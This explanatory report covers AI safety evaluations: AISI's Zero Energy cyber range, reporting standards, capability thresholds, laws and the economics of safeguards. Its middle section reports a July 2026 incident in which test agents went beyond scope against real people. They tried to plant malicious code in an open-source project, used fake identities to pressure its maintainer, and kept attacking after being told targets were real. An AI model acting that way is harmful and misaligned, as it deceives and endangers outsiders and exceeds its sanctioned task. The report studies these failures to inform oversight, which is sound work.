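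These figures soon became out of date. In 2026 AISI found that the doubling rate had increased and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It describes the set of tasks behind this estimate as narrow, and larger computing budgets could explain some of the apparent acceleration. But results on the ranges also suggest faster progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks, and by December two newer models had solved a much harder range called Zero Energy.

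Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the simulated network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security. The designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and succeeds if it recovers a secret that gives it administrative control of the research systems.

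| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, possibly for its fastest run. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A limit of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of the runs and made the model look much weaker.

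The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. It still distinguishes the GPT-6 models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI may need a harder one to measure later models. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges.

The Jakarta Post quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models themselves, which might perform better with better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance. But some features of the range made the attack easier than it would be against a real company. A configuration error let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protection, and no person or AI responded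 to the intrusion. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

AI models may therefore succeed less often against real organisations than they did in the test. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, who can detect and respond to attacks. This would make the tests more realistic but also more expensive. The results would also depend on the defenders' skill, so evaluators would need to set two models against equally skilled defenders to compare them fairly.

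Zero Energy also doesn't replace a human trial, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A new trial could give novices an agent and compare their results with those of the agent alone, in line with the advice of Vaccaro and colleagues. The trial would also show whether novices can set up the agent.

### When agents under test targeted real people

Realistic tests can put outsiders at risk. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, explains that agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

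AISI had asked the agents to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which accepts contributions from outsiders. It created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code, but that person refused. The agent also tried to get other people to run malicious code. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm.

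Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

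AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, so they did not break out of their test environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond the task. That doesn't fully explain the incident, because some agents acted the same way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that earlier models needed that instruction.

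In October, AISI published a follow-up that tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. The researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far and let it continue. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the model attacked just as often even when they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead.

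Anthropic also replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Every replay started from a situation that had already led to an attack, so the 83% is not the chance of an attack in an ordinary run. But the gap between models suggests that the test conditions alone did not cause the behaviour.

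Evaluators therefore can't keep people safe just by telling a model which targets are real. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, and Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* notes that such reasoning can make a harmful action look harmless to a monitor.

Anthropic had the same problem as AISI. It reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber test runs and found three cases in which models had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems, The Indian Express reported in August. That rate is low, but anyone who tests models on that scale has to plan for rare failures.

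### The new controls and the realism they cost

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluation work. With support from the NCSC, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests and test environments.

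AISI committed to no longer granting internet access by default in future evaluations and to requiring staff to justify each decision to allow it. Punto Informatico describes a broader commitment, reporting that AISI will run future evaluations without internet access.

Restricting internet access makes a test safer but less like a real attack. An attacker can download a new tool or look up a recently discovered weakness, and an agent that can't do so may fail at something it could manage outside the test. Evaluators can put copies of useful tools and documents inside the closed network, but they must guess what the agent will need. The most interesting results would come when a model finds an approach that nobody expected, and that is also when evaluators are most likely to have guessed wrong.

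Live monitoring makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of ten runs, fails in two, and goes out of scope in the other three, which the monitor stops. Its success rate is 50% if evaluators count the stopped runs as failures, or 71% if they leave them out. Neither figure shows what would have happened if the agent had continued, so evaluators should report how many runs the monitor stopped and why.

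Redesigning the tests has drawbacks too, because some changes make them less realistic. AISI now carries out extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route, which removes a source of dangerous behaviour without reducing the test's realism. But telling agents not to deceive anyone makes a test less realistic, because real attackers often trick people into giving them access. An agent that follows this instruction may do worse in the test than it would for a criminal who left the instruction out.

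Simulated people and websites can restore some of the lost realism without putting outsiders at risk. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. AISI still isn't certain when the agents in the July incident understood that they were acting in the real world.

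AISI could estimate how much the controls lower scores by running older, weaker models on the same range with and without internet access. But the effect might be larger for the newest models, which are the hardest to test safely with open access.

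## How results are reported and used in safety decisions

After a test, the British and American institutes can tell the developer what they found, brief officials and publish some of the results. They have no power to stop a release, so what happens next depends mostly on the company's own rules and on laws with more requirements for disclosure than for outside testing.

### Who sees the results

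The people who ran a test know the most about it. The developer learns how its model did and which weaknesses the testers found, but it may never see the questions. Officials may get a confidential briefing, while the public gets a summary or nothing.

The public may learn little about an assessment's results. When two pandemic experts probed GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, the company released only their overall verdict, which was reassuring, and nobody outside the testing group received the details. Turner quotes OpenAI's explanation that publishing specific findings could itself be a safety risk because it would draw attention to harmful ideas. The secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves readers unable to judge how hard the experts tried.

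Evaluators also keep questions private so that models can't learn them in advance, as FedScoop reports Scale AI did with DualChem. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too, since describing how they got a model to perform at its best might help a competitor. It is useful for readers to know which reason applies, because commercial secrecy doesn't make the public safer.

Much information about a test can be published safely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends reporting a redacted example question from each test, human participants' expertise in biology, and their experience with AI.

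McCaslin and colleagues suggest having an independent body vouch for details that must stay secret. The value of that body's statement depends on what it checked. Readers learn much less from "the institute has seen the full method" than from "the institute checked the answer key and agrees that the test was hard enough".

Some studies are never published. Of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine had been published, four were under review and three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. If the most alarming results are the most likely to stay secret, the published results will make models look safer than the full set would. Published accounts can also lack detail. One practitioner complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Another said that researchers can secure the right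 to publish by contract, but an evaluator who depends on the company for access is in a weak position to insist on it.

### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM is a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society while drafting it.

| Group | An example of what a report should include |
|---|---|
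| Relevance to the threat | The kind of attacker and the ability that the test is meant to measure |
| Test design and marking | The number of questions, and how well the graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | Average scores with margins of error, and the number of runs |
| Comparison | Who the human experts were, and how long they had |
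| Interpretation | The conclusion, and what results would have changed it |

A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum requirements, and nothing otherwise. All the information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that appears only in the test's original paper.

The last group matters most for safety decisions. It covers how long the developer's safety team had to consider the results before release, whether anyone disagreed about them, and how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. It also covers whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance. Otherwise, a company could look at the scores first and then set the threshold for danger just above them.

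STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is, so a clear account of a useless test could score full marks. The current version also doesn't fully cover expert red-teaming or human uplift studies, although its appendix gives some preliminary advice on uplift studies.

### One published assessment against the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 scored 59% on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the older o1 model, which suggests that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems.

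OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them with its recommended format, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement, and a reader who knew only the first scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so this was hardly concealment.

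The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long-form questions. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. None of the three included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

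The companies could improve their reporting by copying one another. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology score but no human score for comparison, while the other two gave a human score but no margins of error. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. They acknowledge that the experts took the harder format of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

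All three researchers also helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard, though two people scored most of the tests separately and the companies' safety teams checked the results. The more serious problem is that a STREAM total weights every criterion equally, which makes it less useful than a list of what is missing. Leaving out who graded the answers lowers the total as much as leaving out whether safeguards were on, though the second omission could reverse the meaning of a result.

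### How developers turn evidence into action

Most leading developers have a written framework that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger protection. Each developer decides which test results would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and what the developer must do if a model reaches one.

McCaslin and colleagues include an invented example of such a rule. The company moves a model to a higher risk level if at least three of these five things happen:

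- The model beats the average human expert on two or more question sets.
- It raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests show a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- Most of an expert panel thinks that the model needs stronger safeguards.

The company shares the rule with the British and American institutes before testing, which makes it hard to change unnoticed. But the rule is a poor one because it requires three signs out of five to trigger stronger protection. Combining results makes sense when each is weak, but one very strong result should be sufficient. Under this rule, a trial in which AI raised novices' success from 7% to 60% would not be enough by itself.

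OpenAI was more cautious in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and use software. It treated the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In effect, OpenAI assumed the danger was present unless it could rule it out. The "High" rating triggered stronger safeguards.

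Active Site's trial was underway but still months from producing results. If OpenAI had waited for them, it would have had to release the product without the extra protection or delay it for a long time. The later finding of no significant uplift doesn't show that the decision was wrong. OpenAI had to decide in July, when models were outscoring virologists and nobody had yet tested whether that would help a novice in the laboratory.

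In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic uses separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with novel ones. In June it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, even though it thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Separate thresholds for known and new weapons make sense because they need different evidence. Trials with novices on established procedures are relevant to known weapons, but provide almost no evidence about whether a model could help specialists invent new ones. Evaluators have to assess that through expert probing and tests of scientific creativity, which are harder to score and have less settled pass marks. The evidence is therefore weaker for the new-weapons threshold, even though the outcome it covers could be worse.

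### When an institute's finding changed something

Companies often mention that a government has tested their model, which makes it easy to overestimate the effect of the testing. Readers can be sure that an institute's finding mattered only if someone has named both the finding and the change that followed.

The best documented cases concern weaknesses in safeguards and security. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT agent, which could have let an attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also said it had made technical fixes and further trained its filters in response to AISI's reports on its biological safeguards. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests, and that it had restructured its safeguards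 in response.

The companies benefit from looking cooperative, but their accounts are specific enough to be credible. Outside evaluators who don't work for a government can have the same effect. SecureBio's finding about refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to supply an updated version.

In other cases, an institute's results are public but nobody has linked them to a change. The business magazine Raconteur describes AISI's published tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI found several ways past Claude's safeguards, but the article doesn't link that finding to any decision by Anthropic. Governments could use the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 as a warning, but it could not reverse the public release of the model's weights.

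There appears to be no equally clear public case in which an institute's finding about a model's capabilities, rather than its safeguards, delayed or prevented a release. Such cases may have been kept confidential. But a company can also act much more easily on a flaw in its safeguards, because it can fix the flaw in days and still release on time. If a model is found to be too capable, the company may have to restrict a product it has spent heavily on.

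### What the law requires

In Paskov and colleagues' summary, the EU's AI Act requires evaluations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of them. The table also shows whether each law requires anyone outside the company to be involved.

| Rule | Main duty on testing | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks | Not routinely, but the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
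| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories follow more detailed rules and report to the AI Office | Normally yes, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish their safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | No, but they must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers must publish similar information | No |

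The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to use independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. Much of what they report goes to regulators and not to the public.

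California takes nearly the opposite approach, requiring more public disclosure but letting companies test their own models. A company can comply without using outside evaluators as long as it discloses that it used none. Disclosure still puts some pressure on companies, because one that ignores its published framework risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. But the law requires only a summary of the test results, and those results will be unreliable if the test was badly designed.

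### What the United States relies on instead

No comparable federal duty applies in the United States, where testing depends on agreements with developers. CAISI, now called CAISSI, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), these allow the government to test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre has also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

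Outsiders find it increasingly hard to see what those agreements produce. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) describes it as a way to test hacking capabilities in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. But Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when testing would begin. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

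CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, adds that the centre has no permanent leader. It also cites two unnamed former officials who say the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could soften the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Both could happen. Publishing the test methods and at least a summary of each result would help show whether politics was affecting the findings.

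Six large companies have separately signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models, and to aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An external auditor could improve on self-assessment, but each company chooses and pays its own, and the milestones Reuters lists don't include publishing the auditor's findings.

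### A worked decision: removing safeguards

A company that wants to remove its biological safeguards could cite Active Site's trial, which found no significant uplift on the core laboratory tasks. Multiplying the control arm's 6.6% success rate by the researchers' pooled risk ratio, and by the two ends of its interval, roughly estimates the success rate with AI assistance and the range compatible with the trial's results.

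| Risk ratio | Success with AI | Change per 100 people who try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (bottom of the interval) | 4.6% | 2 fewer successes |
| 1.32 (best estimate) | 8.7% | 2 more |
| 2.35 (top of the interval) | 15.5% | 9 more |

"No significant uplift" means that the results are compatible with AI having no effect, but they are also compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success. The company would be treating a failure to detect uplift as proof that there is none.

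The company also has to consider what the safeguards cost. The following figures are invented. Each year, 20 novices attempt an attack. Of those who manage the core tasks, 1% go on to carry one out, and an attack does $10 billion of damage. Safeguards prevent half of the extra attacks that AI would otherwise make possible. At the top of the interval, the extra damage without safeguards would average:

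20 × 8.9% × 1% × $10 billion ≈ $178 million a year

Safeguards would prevent half of that, or about $89 million a year. If the true ratio is 1.32, the best estimate, they would prevent only about $21 million a year. The next table shows how large the ratio would have to be for safeguards to be worth their cost.

| Yearly cost of safeguards | Smallest ratio at which they pay | What the trial shows |
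|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1.08 | Far too small an effect for the trial to detect |
| $20 million | 1.30 | Almost exactly the best estimate |
| $50 million | 1.76 | Well within the interval |
| $100 million | 2.52 | Just above the interval |

Cheap safeguards are worth having even if AI helps attackers only slightly, and no trial of this size could rule out a slight effect. Very expensive safeguards may not be justified even on a pessimistic reading of the trial. The damage an attack would do matters just as much. If an attack did $100 billion of damage, safeguards costing $100 million a year would be worth the money at an uplift ratio of only 1.15.

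Safeguards cost money for computing and staff, but their biggest drawback may be that they obstruct legitimate research. When a model refuses a biologist's harmless question, the biologist may lose time or switch to another model. Companies can reduce this problem without removing protection for everyone, as OpenAI did when it gave approved organisations a biology model that refuses less often.

Removing safeguards after a reassuring trial also carries a risk that the table leaves out, because the company may have none ready if a later trial is alarming. METR points out that recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. It recommends building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, and using them early enough to learn from customers' complaints and reduce wrongful refusals.

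A trial could justify removing safeguards if the upper end of its uncertainty interval fell below the ratio at which safeguards become worthwhile. It would also have to test the model in question, or a more capable one, with people who resemble the attackers of concern. Active Site's trial doesn't meet that standard for current models, because its participants were novices and its models dated from mid-2025.

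### Trials every six months

Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. Because this is too short for a human trial, the in-depth trials that METR proposes running about twice a year would be separate from releases. Companies would still use question sets for each new model.

The proposal assumes that companies can reverse their decisions. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a developer that runs the model only on its own computers can tighten the safeguards. METR argues that a few months of higher risk before then may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. It accepts that this reasoning fails if a release can't be undone, the possible harm is too great or the wait for the next trial is too long.

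The wait could be longer than six months. A model released just after one trial had begun would have to be tested in the next, which would start six months later. If that trial took two months to run and two to analyse, the results would arrive ten months after the release. Even ten months may be optimistic, given that Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published its paper in 2026.

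By then, tightening the safeguards might achieve less. If open-weight models trail closed ones by as little time in biology as AISI found in cyber tasks, someone who lost access to a closed model after ten months could download an open-weight one that was about as capable. The company also can't take back advice its model has already given.

METR mentions that a continuous trial, which recruits new participants as new models appear, could shorten the wait. This would give earlier warning of a large change, but it would leave fewer participants for each model. An AI arm of 77 people divided among four models would have about 19 for each, far too few to measure anything but a very large effect. It would be more practical to give developers and institutes confidential early results and publish the full analysis later.

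Trials twice a year are still a good idea for closed models. If each cost as much as Active Site's, two would come to about $3.8 million a year, which is little for the industry as a whole. METR suggests that companies could share the cost or that institutes could run the trials. But the organisers and developers should agree beforehand which results would lead to tighter safeguards, because otherwise they would only argue about what to do after a worrying result.

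#### Open-weight models

The proposal works badly for open-weight models. The developer can't recall them, so a later trial might reveal a danger that no one can remove. Users can also keep improving the model for years. STREAM asks developers of these models to predict how performance might improve over the next 12 to 24 months, compared with three to six months for other models. Such forecasts are uncertain, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that the model will never become more useful to an attacker.

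For a highly capable open-weight model, the trial should therefore come before the release. A developer could first offer the model through its own website, with safeguards on, while researchers tested a version without them, and then publish the weights only if the results were reassuring. This would delay researchers and businesses who need their own copy. It would also achieve little if a competitor had already released an equally capable model, so evaluators should compare the new model with what people can already download as well as with the internet alone. But a delay of some months is a small drawback compared with releasing dangerous weights that can't be recalled.

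### Objections to the current arrangements

Critics argue that voluntary access makes an institute dependent on the companies it is meant to check. A company can withhold a model, limit testing time or decline to renew its agreement, and an institute that fears losing access may soften what it publishes. Defenders can reply that cooperation has given institutes things a legal order might not, such as frank technical discussions and models without safeguards. That is a good reason to keep cooperating, but not to rely on goodwill alone. A legal right to a minimum level of access would protect the institute when a company's interests changed, and the institute and the company could still agree to more.

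Short testing windows are the most serious practical weakness. McCaslin and colleagues cite past releases in which teams had only hours or days to consider the results. Their example of good practice allows two weeks after testing to discuss the results, and another ten days before release. CAISI's agreements reduce the time pressure by letting it continue testing after release. This helps with a closed model, but it makes the first months of public use part of the test. Developers should at least disclose how long the evaluators had, so that readers can distinguish a finding of "no serious risk" after six weeks from the same finding after three days.

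According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of common testing standards between the British and American institutes. Their objection is reasonable, because a company that gets two conflicting results may not know which to act on. But the companies are no more consistent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported results on versions of the same virology test in spring 2025, and differences in format and reporting made their scores hard to compare.

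It would be better for the institutes to share a small core of tests, run the same way everywhere, with each free to add its own. Requiring identical tests would be a mistake, because a flaw in them would mislead every institute at once, and developers would have only one set of questions to prepare for. STREAM could help even before the institutes agree on those tests, because readers who know the format, the safeguards and the comparison group can often work out why two results differ.
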